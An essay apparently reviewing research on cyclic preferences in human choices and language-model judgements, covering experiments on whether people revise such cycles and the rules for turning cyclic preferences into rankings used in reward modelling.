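Tripathi and colleagues measured how often Llama 3 models gave intransitive judgements about answers from UltraFeedback, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. The smaller model did this in 10.8% of samples and the larger one in 7.6%. When the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%.

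Some of these judgements may depend on the order in which the answers appear. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removes this effect by having each model compare every pair of summaries in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same. At most 1.7% of the remaining groups of three contained a cycle, and half of the test conditions had none. However, the samples were small, so a condition with no cycles among 117 groups could still have a true cycle rate of about 2.5%.

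The filter may discard the comparisons in which cycles are most common, so it is too early to conclude that order explains nearly all the cycles. A verdict is most likely to change with the order when two summaries are about equally good, so the filter probably removes many close comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models are less transitive when items are close in quality, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes cycles among near-equal options as ubiquitous.

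How often cycles occur also seems to depend on the task. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports earlier findings that cycles are more common with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks. It suggests that a document can be relevant to a difficult query in several ways, so different comparisons may be based on different kinds of relevance. Fred's cycle also depended on more than one criterion.

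More capable models appear to have fewer cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. Models that scored higher on an index of general capability were less likely to make choices that formed a cycle among three random questions (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend came from weaker models that often chose whichever question appeared in a certain position. Without the six models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. In choices between occupational tasks, the trend largely disappeared after a similar exclusion.

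Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for a study of coherence, but the cause matters for training data. Developers can correct for position effects by swapping the order of the options, while they have no equally simple remedy for the cycles that remain. The models in this experiment were also choosing tasks for themselves, so their cycle rates may not apply when models judge other models' answers.

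### Several rankings in one model

Shifting rankings might explain the cycles in AI labels, as they might explain people's. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, call a language model a "parliament of thoughts". It learns from text by millions of authors with conflicting values, so successive answers might reflect different values.

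The experimenters tested seven models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The experimenters varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders. In one typical result, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

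Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it chooses A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Nearly all the models violated the condition by more than random variation would explain. The violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

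This rules out a single set of scores with the same kind of noise for every item, but it doesn't show that there are several rankings. Xing's annotator with uneven attention has only one ranking and still breaks the condition, choosing B over C 88% of the time but A over C only 60%. Someone can also break it without having a preference cycle.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. For each choice, it selects one set at random and applies the Bradley–Terry model, with some chance of a random guess instead. In most cases it predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on the half-life and runaway-car tasks. They did not compare it with a model that allows cycles, such as a strength-of-preference function, so the results don't show which explanation is better. Checking the triangle inequality, which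 every mixture of this kind must satisfy, would be a more direct test.

The extra rankings do not always represent different values. One version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two of its sets of scores and 41st in its main one. This seems to be a factual error, which a developer would want to correct.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to people's choices in the runaway-car dilemmas. One set of scores, covering 59% of the choices, favoured saving children and pregnant women, while another, covering 26%, favoured saving doctors and executives. Because the choices came from many people, the different rankings may belong to different people, and they are not evidence that any one person switches between them.

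### How Skywork curates its labels

Developers can also change the labels before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and selected 26 million of them to train eight reward models. The selection procedure checks one comparison at a time and does not search for cycles, but it can still remove them.

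People checked a small part of the data, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, with the human labels as examples, and the team trained a reward model on the results. The team repeated this process eight times. For the rest of the data, they kept the labels that matched the reward model's predictions and had language models judge the other comparisons again. A second filter used another reward model, trained only on comparisons that people had checked.

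Suppose the data contain three labels that form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The reward model gives each answer one score, so its scores must contradict at least one of these labels, which language models then judge again. If they reverse the label, the cycle is gone. This improves the data if the label was a mistake, but if a person really had all three preferences, the procedure has removed one of them because it did not fit a ranking.

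Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes. Liu and colleagues reversed them, added them to the training data for one experimental model, and raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. These benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model prefers the answer marked as better, so they probably wouldn't reveal the loss of a genuine cycle.

The experiments with human annotators fit Xing's account of attention. When people saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they were given notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Helping annotators notice more could therefore improve their labels without changing how the reward model represents preferences.

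### Asking the same annotator again

To find an individual cycle in this kind of data, researchers would need one annotator to compare every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, more than once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) partly meets this requirement. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

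They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Each question had only two answers, so no cycle could appear, but the results give an idea of how unreliable such choices are.

Birnbaum's method gives an error rate of 20% when answers are contradictory 32% of the time. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of three answers and makes mistakes at this rate on every pair. They produce a cycle if they misjudge only the pair of best and worst answers (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%), or if they misjudge both neighbouring pairs but get the other pair right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%), so 16% of their rounds would contain a cycle.

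The true error rate may be lower, because some participants may have changed their minds over the three days, and they could also answer "about the same" the second time. Even so, one round of comparisons would be poor evidence that an annotator has cyclic preferences. Twenty choices per pair, as in Tversky's experiment, would mean 60 comparisons for one prompt with three answers. Annotators would probably start to recognise the answers, and might repeat their earlier choices from memory instead of judging again.

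## Whether people give up their cycles when they reflect

Asking someone the same question twice shows whether they repeat their answer, but not whether they would keep it after seeing that it conflicts with their other answers. Theories of idealised desires depend on whether they would keep it. A few experiments have tested this by showing people their conflicting choices and letting them make changes. An hour or two in a laboratory falls far short of full information and perfect reasoning, but it comes closer to idealisation than recording what people choose.

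### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. If a participant selected the transitivity rule and then chose black over grey and grey over white, they would automatically get black instead of white. Without the rule, they would make that last choice themselves. Most participants (83%) selected the transitivity rule. Only 11% selected the opposite rule, which would complete a cycle by giving them white instead of black.

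The participants then chose between actual gambles, and 43% of those who had selected the transitivity rule broke it at least once. The experimenters showed them the rule next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. There were 41 violations of transitivity, and the online appendix by Nielsen and Rehbeck allows us to separate them into two kinds:

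| Response | Cycles among three gambles | Conflicts in a price list |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 5 | 22 |
| Dropped the rule | 2 | 0 |
| Left the conflict | 2 | 5 |
| Changed their choices but still broke the rule | 0 | 5 |

In the price list, participants compared a gamble, with a 75% chance of $25 and a 25% chance of $5, to sure amounts from $14 to $16.50. Someone who chooses $14.50 over the gamble and the gamble over $15 has a cycle if they also prefer $15 to $14.50. Few people would defend such a cycle. It is probably a mistake by someone who finds the gamble and the sure amounts about equally good, so it is weak evidence about whether Fred would give up his preferences about lunch.

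That leaves nine cycles among three gambles. People removed five of them by changing their choices. In a second version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they removed three out of five cycles. These 14 cycles, eight of which were removed, are too few to support a general conclusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, also point out that one gamble in each of these sets was clearly better than the others in its average prize and its worst outcomes. They suspect that people who produced a cycle there were not paying attention.

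Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether people changed their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its opposite. Of the six rules, they found a clear difference only for transitivity and for the rule that adding a third option should not change someone's choice between two. Their new experiment with 451 people tested only the second of these, because so few people select the opposite of transitivity. Participants corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 71% in the original experiment. The result for transitivity might also shrink if someone repeated that test.

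### Ranking retirement plans

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports a larger study with many more cycles. In it, 596 Cornell students made imaginary choices about investing for retirement. They compared all ten pairs of five investment plans in each of three formats. If a student's choices within a format contained a cycle, the student saw a message saying that the researchers could not work out how to rank the plans involved, and asking whether the student would like to rank them. Students could tick a box to refuse. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the 596 students repeated the whole procedure.

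These 237 students saw such a message 591 times and agreed to rank the plans 72.9% of the time. At the start of the first session, their choices contained 38.1% of the cycles the researchers could have counted. By the end of the second session, the figure was 5.3%.

This fall is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who fills in a ranking has transitive preferences on paper, even if they fill it in at random. The change between the sessions is more informative. The average student had cycles in 1.1 of the three formats at the start of the first session and in 0.1 at the end. At the start of the second session the average was back up to 0.8, and it then fell to 0.2. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, so they could not just reuse their old ranking, but they still do not seem to have left the first session with a settled way of comparing such plans.

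Benjamin and colleagues checked whether students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. Among those who saw the same sums of money twice, 72.5% of first answers and 77.7% of final answers matched across the sessions. These figures cover all their choices, not only those in cycles. Assuming each student had one fixed preference in every pair, Birnbaum's method gives an error rate of about 16% for first answers and about 13% for final answers. Reconsidering their choices removed most of the cycles but made the students only slightly more consistent over time.

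When students refused to rank the plans, 45.6% said that they didn't know which they preferred, 15% that the plans were all equally good and 13.8% that ranking them was too hard. These answers could come from cyclic preferences, from having no preference or from not trying very hard, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. Many of these students sound like Sandmann's Sophie, who is undecided about what to study. A student who was content with a cycle would have had to write in a reason, because none of the listed ones fit. Few students wrote one in, and most of those complained that they were tired or that the task was difficult.

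### When people keep their cycles

Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method favours the rules. A simple rule is attractive when nobody mentions any reason to break it, such as the wish to avoid regret. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore changed the design. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They also used gambles that regret might lead people to choose in a cycle, and displayed the prizes so that people could see what they might miss. In one set, the three gambles were:

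| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who wants to avoid regret may choose Y over X for fear of missing €14, Z over Y for fear of missing €9, and X over Z for fear of missing €24.

Of the 237 participants in the main experiment, in Bonn, 68% wanted the transitivity rule to determine their choices, and 67 broke it. All participants could then revise their choices. Of the 67, 30 rejected the rule and their final choices still broke it, while 11 accepted the rule and their final choices fit it. The other 26 gave less clear answers, for example by accepting the rule and continuing to break it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, by contrast, participants corrected 27 violations, and there were only two in which the person dropped the rule and kept their choices.

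Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had selected the rule at the start. With the same restriction, 43% of the clear cases in Bonn were intentional violations, still far more than two out of 29. The display does not seem to explain the rest of the difference. When Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the gambles in a plain list that hid which prizes went together, 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were intentional.

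But "intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. Someone might turn down the rule because they like to make their own decisions, then leave all their choices alone because they are tired. Herweg and colleagues would count this person as breaking transitivity on purpose. Across the four rules they tested, people had rejected the rule from the start in about 70% of the intentional violations. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person went back and changed at least one choice.

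### Principle, pressure or discovery

People may remove a cycle because they accept transitivity as a principle, because they feel they ought to look consistent, or because they have realised what they wanted all along. Nielsen and Rehbeck call the original choices mistakes in any of these cases, if the person wouldn't stand by them after understanding the conflict. The difference matters for a theory of idealised desires, because only in the last case was there already a ranking to find.

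Pressure to look consistent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When people had selected the opposite of the transitivity rule and then made choices that broke this opposite rule, they dropped it in 11 of 22 cases, so they were not just obeying whatever rule they were shown. Just under half of participants also preferred to be paid according to their revised choices, even when the alternative was payment according to their original choices plus $1.

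The Cornell students did not accept every kind of consistency either. Some made different investments later in life depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe plan. This inconsistency appeared in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, although they had several chances to remove it. It may reflect a real concern with what might have been, like the regret that produces some cycles.

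The study's safeguards against pressure are weaker for cycles. The researchers tested whether students would change pairs of choices that already agreed, and students did so only 1.9% of the time. But the researchers ran no such test for cycles, such as inviting students with a consistent ranking to abandon it. Telling students that their plans could not be ranked also suggests that the plans should be ranked. To counter this, the researchers had first described a man on a game show whose preferences among three prizes form a cycle. Just over half of the students said they could imagine feeling like him about some choices.

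Someone can also accept transitivity as a principle without having a ranking. Thoma's tenant might sincerely want stable, transitive preferences about flats and still have no idea which flat to put first. If she then ranks them, she may be deciding on an order rather than reporting one she already had.

### Which preference people give up

If people discover a ranking they already had, they should reach the same one each time they reflect. A person can break the cycle among the three jobs by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking. Someone who picked one of these rankings at random would therefore repeat their earlier answer a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that something in the person's preferences favoured one ranking, although they might also remember their earlier answer.

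Neither study reports whether people who started with the same cycle broke it in the same way. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the cycles that people removed, but don't report which choices they changed. Benjamin and colleagues report only general tendencies across all revisions. Students moved slightly towards riskier plans, but this may just mean that they made fewer errors, since a statistical model of their choices showed no systematic change in their attitude to risk. The researchers expected students to revise towards what they had chosen in the simpler formats, but found no sign of this.

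Even if everyone had changed the same choice, the experimenters might have influenced them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity rule keeps two of a person's choices and replaces the third. Participants could change any of the three, but the screen explained what the third choice would have been under the rule, which drew attention to one way of breaking the cycle.

An AI assistant that pointed out a cycle to its user could unintentionally have the same influence. It would be safer to show all three choices together, make it easy to keep them, and ask again a few weeks later.

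### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that people usually have consistent underlying preferences to discover. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticise "preference purification", their name for economists' attempts to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a consistent inner agent surrounded by a layer of faulty psychology, and assumes that removing the faults would reveal the inner agent's preferences.

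The critics discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whichever food is displayed most prominently. Suppose someone takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Neither choice has to be a mistake, because the person may know everything relevant about both foods and just feel more like eating the one at the front. Better reasoning, memory and self-control would not necessarily change that feeling. The critics conclude that there is no psychological reason to expect consistent preferences once the errors are gone.

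The same argument applies to cycles. We cannot assume that a part of Fred has always had a fixed exchange rate between money and taste. He might adopt one after someone points out the cycle, but that rate would be a result of the conversation.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can use the idea of purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. Benjamin and colleagues quote his description of such preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to an actual person. Hausman accepts that the idea is of little use if nobody can learn about these preferences from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors, but say they haven't tested this against people's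 later decisions in real life.

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim instead asks whether someone made a choice under good conditions for processing information. If so, in his view, the choice deserves respect, whether or not it expresses a hidden preference.

Both replies preserve the idea that some choices deserve more weight than others, but neither shows that those choices will form a ranking. A person might affirm one account of what matters to them this month and a different one next month, or dispute every account that removes their cycle. The 30 people in Bonn who rejected transitivity and kept violating it may have been doing the latter.

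### The order in which people learn things

Even if full information always removes cycles, the person's final preferences may depend on the order in which they take in the information. David Sobel raised this objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati developed a similar one in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To compare several possible lives, the idealised person is supposed to know what it would be like to live each one. But living through one life will change the memories, tastes and concerns they bring to the next.

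Suppose that, of the three jobs in the person's cycle, A leaves plenty of free time and C pays very well. Two idealised versions of this person get to know all three jobs. The first starts with A and comes to treasure free evenings, so it now prefers A to C and ranks the jobs A, B, C. The second starts with C and gets used to the money, so it now prefers C to B and ranks them C, A, B. Both know the same facts about the jobs and have coherent preferences, but they disagree about which job is best for the same person.

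Sobel's precautions for testing ice cream are harder to apply to whole lives. He considers giving the idealised person amnesia after each life, so that they come to the next one fresh. But to compare the lives, the person must eventually get all the memories back, and they might react to so many memories in more than one way. If the amnesia remained, they would lack the information that idealisation was meant to supply.

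A theory could instead rely only on preferences that are the same in every order. In the example, both versions still prefer A to B, but they disagree about A and C and about B and C. If these were the only two orders, the theory would imply that A is better for the person than B, but it wouldn't determine whether A or C is best.

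## Which rule should remove a cycle

A system that has to recommend a job today can't wait to see which ranking the person would reach after long reflection. It could instead apply a cycle-removal rule, a procedure that turns cyclic preferences into a full or partial ranking. Economists and computer scientists have proposed rules that give different results for the running example, in which a person chooses job A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 60% of the time.

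| Rule | Result for the three jobs | What the rule needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the weakest preference | A, B, C | How consistently the person chooses in each pair |
| Fit a score to each job | A, C, B | The same, and how often each pair came up |
| Keep only preferences that no third option contradicts | No ranking | Which job the person prefers in each pair |
| Never overrule a choice | Depends on what the person picks from all three | Choices from larger sets |
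| Correct the cause of the cycle | Depends on the cause | How the person came to choose |

A theory of idealised desires needs a rule that produces an answer and rests on a principle the person can accept as a way of settling what they want.

### Changing as little as possible

In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav starts from the idea that a repair should keep as much of the person's preferences as it can. Replacing them all with indifference would remove every cycle, but it would also discard everything the person preferred.

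To measure the size of a change, niplav draws each option as a point, with an arrow from the preferred option to the other one. A repair adds and removes arrows until they form a ranking, and the best repair makes the fewest changes. The three jobs have three arrows between them, and reversing any one arrow produces a ranking. Each reversal counts as two changes, because it removes an arrow and adds the opposite one, so three repairs tie for best. They produce the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

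Ties like this are common. Across all possible sets of arrows among three options, niplav found an average of 3.9 equally good repairs, and only 9% of the sets had a single best one. With four options, the average rose to 9.4. But many of these sets lack an arrow between some pairs of options, so the figures would be lower for people who have a preference in every pair.

Some cycles have a single best repair. Suppose someone ranks four holidays in the order W, X, Y, Z, except that they prefer Z to W. The preference for Z over W is the only one that appears in every cycle, so it is the only one whose reversal alone would produce a ranking.

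The obvious way to remove the cycle among the three jobs is to reverse the preference the person shows least consistently, which is C over A. The ranking is then A, B, C.

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, reach the same answer with a more general method. For each choice, they count how many of the available options a ranking places above the one the person chose. They add up these counts over all the person's choices and pick the ranking with the lowest total. When every choice is between two options, the total is just the number of choices that contradict the ranking. If the person makes 100 choices in each pair of jobs, the totals are:

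| Ranking | Choices that contradict it, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 |
| C, A, B | 120 |
| A, C, B | 140 |
| B, C, A | 160 |
| B, A, C | 180 |
| C, B, A | 200 |

The result depends on how often each pair comes up. If the person had faced A and C 300 times instead of 100, the total would be 220 for A, B, C and 200 for C, A, B, so C would come first. That makes sense if the aim is to summarise the person's past choices. But the number of times a recruiter offered A alongside C is not evidence about which job is better for the person.

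Apesteguia and Ballester interpret the total as a loss of welfare, because it counts the better options the person passed over. This assumes that the person has a true ranking. They prove that their method recovers this ranking in a wide range of models where people have one but make mistakes. In 2023, Lu and Netzer extended the result to ordinary consumer choices, but it depends on a condition that some models of imperfect choice violate. If the person has no true ranking, the method still returns the ranking closest to their choices, so you can't tell from the output whether a true ranking exists.

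Someone might well accept that a preference they waver over should give way to one they are sure of. But the choice probability measures how consistently they choose, not how much the choice matters to them. A person may pick the cheaper of two identical mugs 99% of the time and hardly care, yet waver between two careers because so much is at stake. To apply the principle properly, a system would have to ask which of the three preferences the person would be most willing to give up.

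In the later essay on repairing preferences, niplav proves that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large set of options. This hardly matters for three jobs, but it would for thousands of possible answers to a prompt.

### Fitting a score to each option

A system can also spread the conflict over all three pairs, instead of reversing one preference and leaving the others alone as the minimal repair does. The least-squares method does this by picking the scores that minimise the sum of squared errors in the log-odds. If all pairs count equally, these are the scores from the split described earlier: 0.60 for A, −0.15 for C and −0.45 for B, which put the jobs in the order A, C, B. They miss the log-odds by 1.15 in every pair, for a total squared error of 3.97. Scores that matched the first two pairs exactly would miss the third by 3.45, for a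 squared error of 11.9.

As a result, least squares overturns two of the person's three preferences. It ranks A above C and C above B, although the person usually chooses C over A and B over C. B comes last because it loses so heavily to A. If the person asked why C was better for them than B, the only answer would be that they like A much more than B, which does not seem like a reason they should accept.

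niplav considers a version of this method because it is much faster than searching for the smallest repair. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. It also gives a single set of scores, though these may be tied. If all the arrows count equally, the three jobs get the same score. Among the four holidays, W and X tie for first place, and Y and Z tie for last. The method is convenient, but neither its speed nor its single answer is a reason to think that the answer is what the person wants.

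Ordinary reward-model training applies a similar rule. When all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each option's total wins. A wins 90% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, for a total of 1.3. The totals are 0.9 for C and 0.8 for B, so the order is again A, C, B. The fitted scores are about 0.41 for A, −0.14 for C and −0.28 for B.

| Choice | Observed | Least-squares prediction | Bradley–Terry prediction |
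|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 74% | 67% |
| B over C | 70% | 42% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 32% | 37% |

Xing explains that the two methods behave alike because the curve that turns score differences into probabilities is almost straight when every choice probability is close to 50%. The Bradley–Terry scores then approach the least-squares scores, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. The probabilities in this example are further from 50%, so the scores differ, but both methods rank the options in the same order.

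A developer who trains a reward model on this person's choices has therefore picked a rule for removing cycles, perhaps without noticing that the choices contain a cycle. Collecting more comparisons of one kind can then change the person's apparent ranking.

Fitting scores can produce the wrong ranking even when the preferences contain no cycle. The annotator with uneven attention, whose considered ranking is A, B, C, chooses A over B and A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority choice in each pair matches the considered ranking, so a rule that makes the fewest changes would keep that ranking. But B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to only 1.20, because B beats C so often. With C's score set to zero, least squares gives A 1.07 and B 1.33. Xing confirms that exact Bradley–Terry training also puts B above A at this scale.

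niplav shows that least squares leaves a consistent ranking unchanged when all preferences count equally. This guarantee disappears once the method takes account of how consistent each choice is. One might reply that B's large margin over C is a real sign of quality. Even so, the annotator prefers A to both alternatives, and an account of what is good for someone would need a strong reason to put another option first.

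### Keeping only what no third option contradicts

A more cautious rule ranks two options only when the rest of the person's preferences support the ranking. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, defines the best-known rule of this kind. Write x ≽ y to mean that the person likes x at least as much as y. The transitive core places x at least as high as y if, for every other option z:

- whenever z ≽ x, it is also true that z ≽ y; and
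- whenever y ≽ z, it is also true that x ≽ z.

Any option at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and if y is at least as good as some option, x must be too. A third option contradicts a strict preference for x over y if it completes a cycle with x and y.

In the three-job example, the person counts as preferring one job to another if they choose it more than half the time. Their preference for A over B conflicts with their other two preferences, because preferring B to C and C to A would rank B above A. The preferences for B over C and for C over A each conflict with the other two in the same way. The core therefore keeps none of the three preferences and leaves the jobs unranked.

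Nishimura requires every rule of this kind to give a transitive result, and proves that the core is the only one that also meets six further conditions. Transitivity and two of those conditions explain why the jobs stay unranked:

1. The rule's output must be transitive.
2. The rule must not depend on what the options are called. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same cycle again. So if the rule placed A above B, it would also have to place B above C and C above A.
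3. By transitivity, B would then be at least as good as A. But the rule may place B at least as high as A only if the person likes B at least as much as A, and they don't.

The argument relies on the cycle looking the same from every option. The person's choice probabilities of 90%, 70% and 60% break this symmetry, but the core ignores them. Nishimura (2012), a version of the same paper, defends leaving such a cycle unranked as the cautious response, since the preferences give no reason to favour one option over another. A defender of reversing the weakest preference would object that the probabilities the core ignores could have been used to rank the options.

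The result also depends on how one interprets the choices. Nishimura suggests that if someone sometimes chooses x and sometimes y from the same pair, they are indifferent between them. On this reading, the person is indifferent between all three jobs, which isn't a cycle, and the core counts the jobs as equally good. "Equally good" is a stronger conclusion than "unranked". If the jobs are equally good, adding a small bonus to any one of them should make it the best, but if they are unranked, they may stay unranked even with the bonus.

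The core is more informative when cycles come from differences too small to notice. Suppose a person doesn't notice salary differences below $500. They are indifferent between $50,000 and $50,300 and between $50,300 and $50,600, but they prefer $50,600 to $50,000. The core ranks all three salaries correctly. For example, it places $50,300 above $50,000 because $50,600 is noticeably better than $50,000 but not noticeably better than $50,300. Someone who cares about money would probably welcome this correction.

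Among the four holidays, however, the core keeps only the preference for X over Y. Yet five of the six preferences fit a single ranking, and only the preference for Z over W conflicts with it. Many people in this position would say they had made one odd choice and would rather correct it than give up nearly their whole ranking.

The core leaves some pairs unranked, which is useful when the list of options changes. If job A is withdrawn, the least-squares ranking of B and C reverses, because it now depends only on the person's choices between those two. If B is withdrawn, both least squares and the minimal repair switch from placing A above C to placing C above A. An assistant using either rule might recommend A over C in the morning and C over A in the afternoon just because B was withdrawn. The core never reverses a ranking when options are removed. Removing options can only remove contradictions,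 so the core may rank a pair it had left unranked, and one of Nishimura's conditions requires it to keep any ranking it has already given.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, develop a similar idea for risky choices. They look for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, fits the rest in a certain way, and satisfies the independence axiom. This axiom says that mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third should not change which one the person prefers.

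These rules are not neutral, even though they add so little. Nishimura assumes that the person has a complete, transitive ranking and that choice mistakes have hidden parts of it. The 2012 version argues more directly that welfare cannot be cyclic. If it were, swapping z for y, y for x and x for z would make the person better off at every step but leave them with what they started with. Baumann, who thinks Fred's cycle about lunch is rational, could agree that no lunch is best for Fred and still object that the core discards his perfectly good preferences in each pair.

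### Never overruling a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that choices should guide welfare judgements because they are the person's choices, whatever lies behind them, so they do not look for a hidden ranking. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whether the options are just those two or a larger set.

This relation cannot be cyclic if the person makes a choice from every set of options. Suppose it placed A above B, B above C and C above A, and the person had to choose from all three jobs. They could not choose A, because C is above A and is also available. For the same reason, they could not choose B, because A is above it, or C, because B is above it.

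Bernheim and Rangel give an example with the same structure as the three jobs. When choosing between two options, someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but they always choose A from all three. A is then better than B, and B better than C, but A and C are unranked because the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available. Only A is optimal when all three are on offer, but A and C both count as optimal when they are the only options, even though the person then always takes C.

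In this case, one further question resolves most of the cycle. Without it, the system would have only pairwise choices, and Bernheim and Rangel's relation would also be cyclic. So a developer who collects only pairwise comparisons can't use this rule safely, no matter how many they collect.

The rule is much less helpful for a person whose choices vary. The person in the running example chooses each job over each of the others at least 10% of the time, so by this standard no job is better than any other and all three are optimal. To narrow the choice, the system would have to disregard some of the person's choices, such as those made when confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want the reasons stated openly and, where possible, based on objective criteria.

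They also prove that, among all rules that never count a chosen option as worse than another available one, theirs draws the most distinctions. A person who thinks of themselves as the final authority on their own good might endorse that principle. The price is that a single slip counts as much as a firm habit. An example from Apesteguia and Ballester shows how far this can go. Suppose someone makes 100 choices:

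| Options | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 49 |
| B and C | B | 49 |
| A and C | C | 1 |
| A, B and C | B | 1 |

Counting contradictions gives the ranking A, B, C, which only the last two choices contradict. But the person never chose A when C was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion places C above A. It also places B above C and leaves A and B unranked. Two choices out of 100 are therefore enough to make B the only optimal option when all three are available.

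Someone could reasonably say that their one choice from the full set was the most informative, because they could see all the options at once. Butler and Pogrebna's students also seemed to judge lotteries differently when they saw three together. But if Fred picks a lunch at random when all three are available, as Baumann recommends, the extra choices will vary, so the criterion won't rank his lunches.

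### Correcting the cause

All these rules ignore how the person came to have their preferences. If a cycle comes from a mistake, it seems better to find the mistake and see what the person prefers without it. This is also closest to the original aim of idealising desires, to make sure that people understand what they are choosing. Someone who preferred C to A because they misread one of the salaries would want an adviser to point this out rather than fit least-squares scores to their preferences.

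To apply this principle, the system needs a test for what counts as a distortion. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, but the order in which a salesperson presents the cars matters only to whoever is choosing. By this test, a long commute is part of a job, but the type size of the salary in an advert is not.

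Some cases are harder, such as when a person chooses y over x the day before but x over y on the day itself. One could say that the earlier choice is better because it is free from temptation, or that the later one is better because the person can then appreciate the reward properly. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that we cannot decide between these views from the choices alone.

The three jobs raise the same difficulty. In Xing's attention model, as noted earlier, some set of pulls from things like an eye-catching salary will make any considered ranking fit the data. Suppose that attention is 1 in every pair and that the person's considered scores are 2 for the best job, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. These pulls would produce exactly the same choices:

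| Considered ranking | Pull between A and B | Pull between B and C | Pull between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.20 towards A | 0.15 towards C | 2.41 towards C |
| A, C, B | 0.20 towards A | 1.85 towards B | 1.41 towards C |
| C, B, A | 3.20 towards A | 1.85 towards B | 1.59 towards A |

The pulls in every row add up to about 3.45 around the cycle from A to B to C, counting pulls in the opposite direction as negative. With equal attention, the choices determine this total but not how it divides among the pairs.

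Choosing the explanation with the smallest sum of squared pulls is the same as applying the least-squares rule, so it also gives A, C, B. The rule can now be explained as a way of correcting mistakes, but only by assuming that the distortion is spread evenly over the three pairs. That assumption is false if one misleading advert caused the whole cycle.

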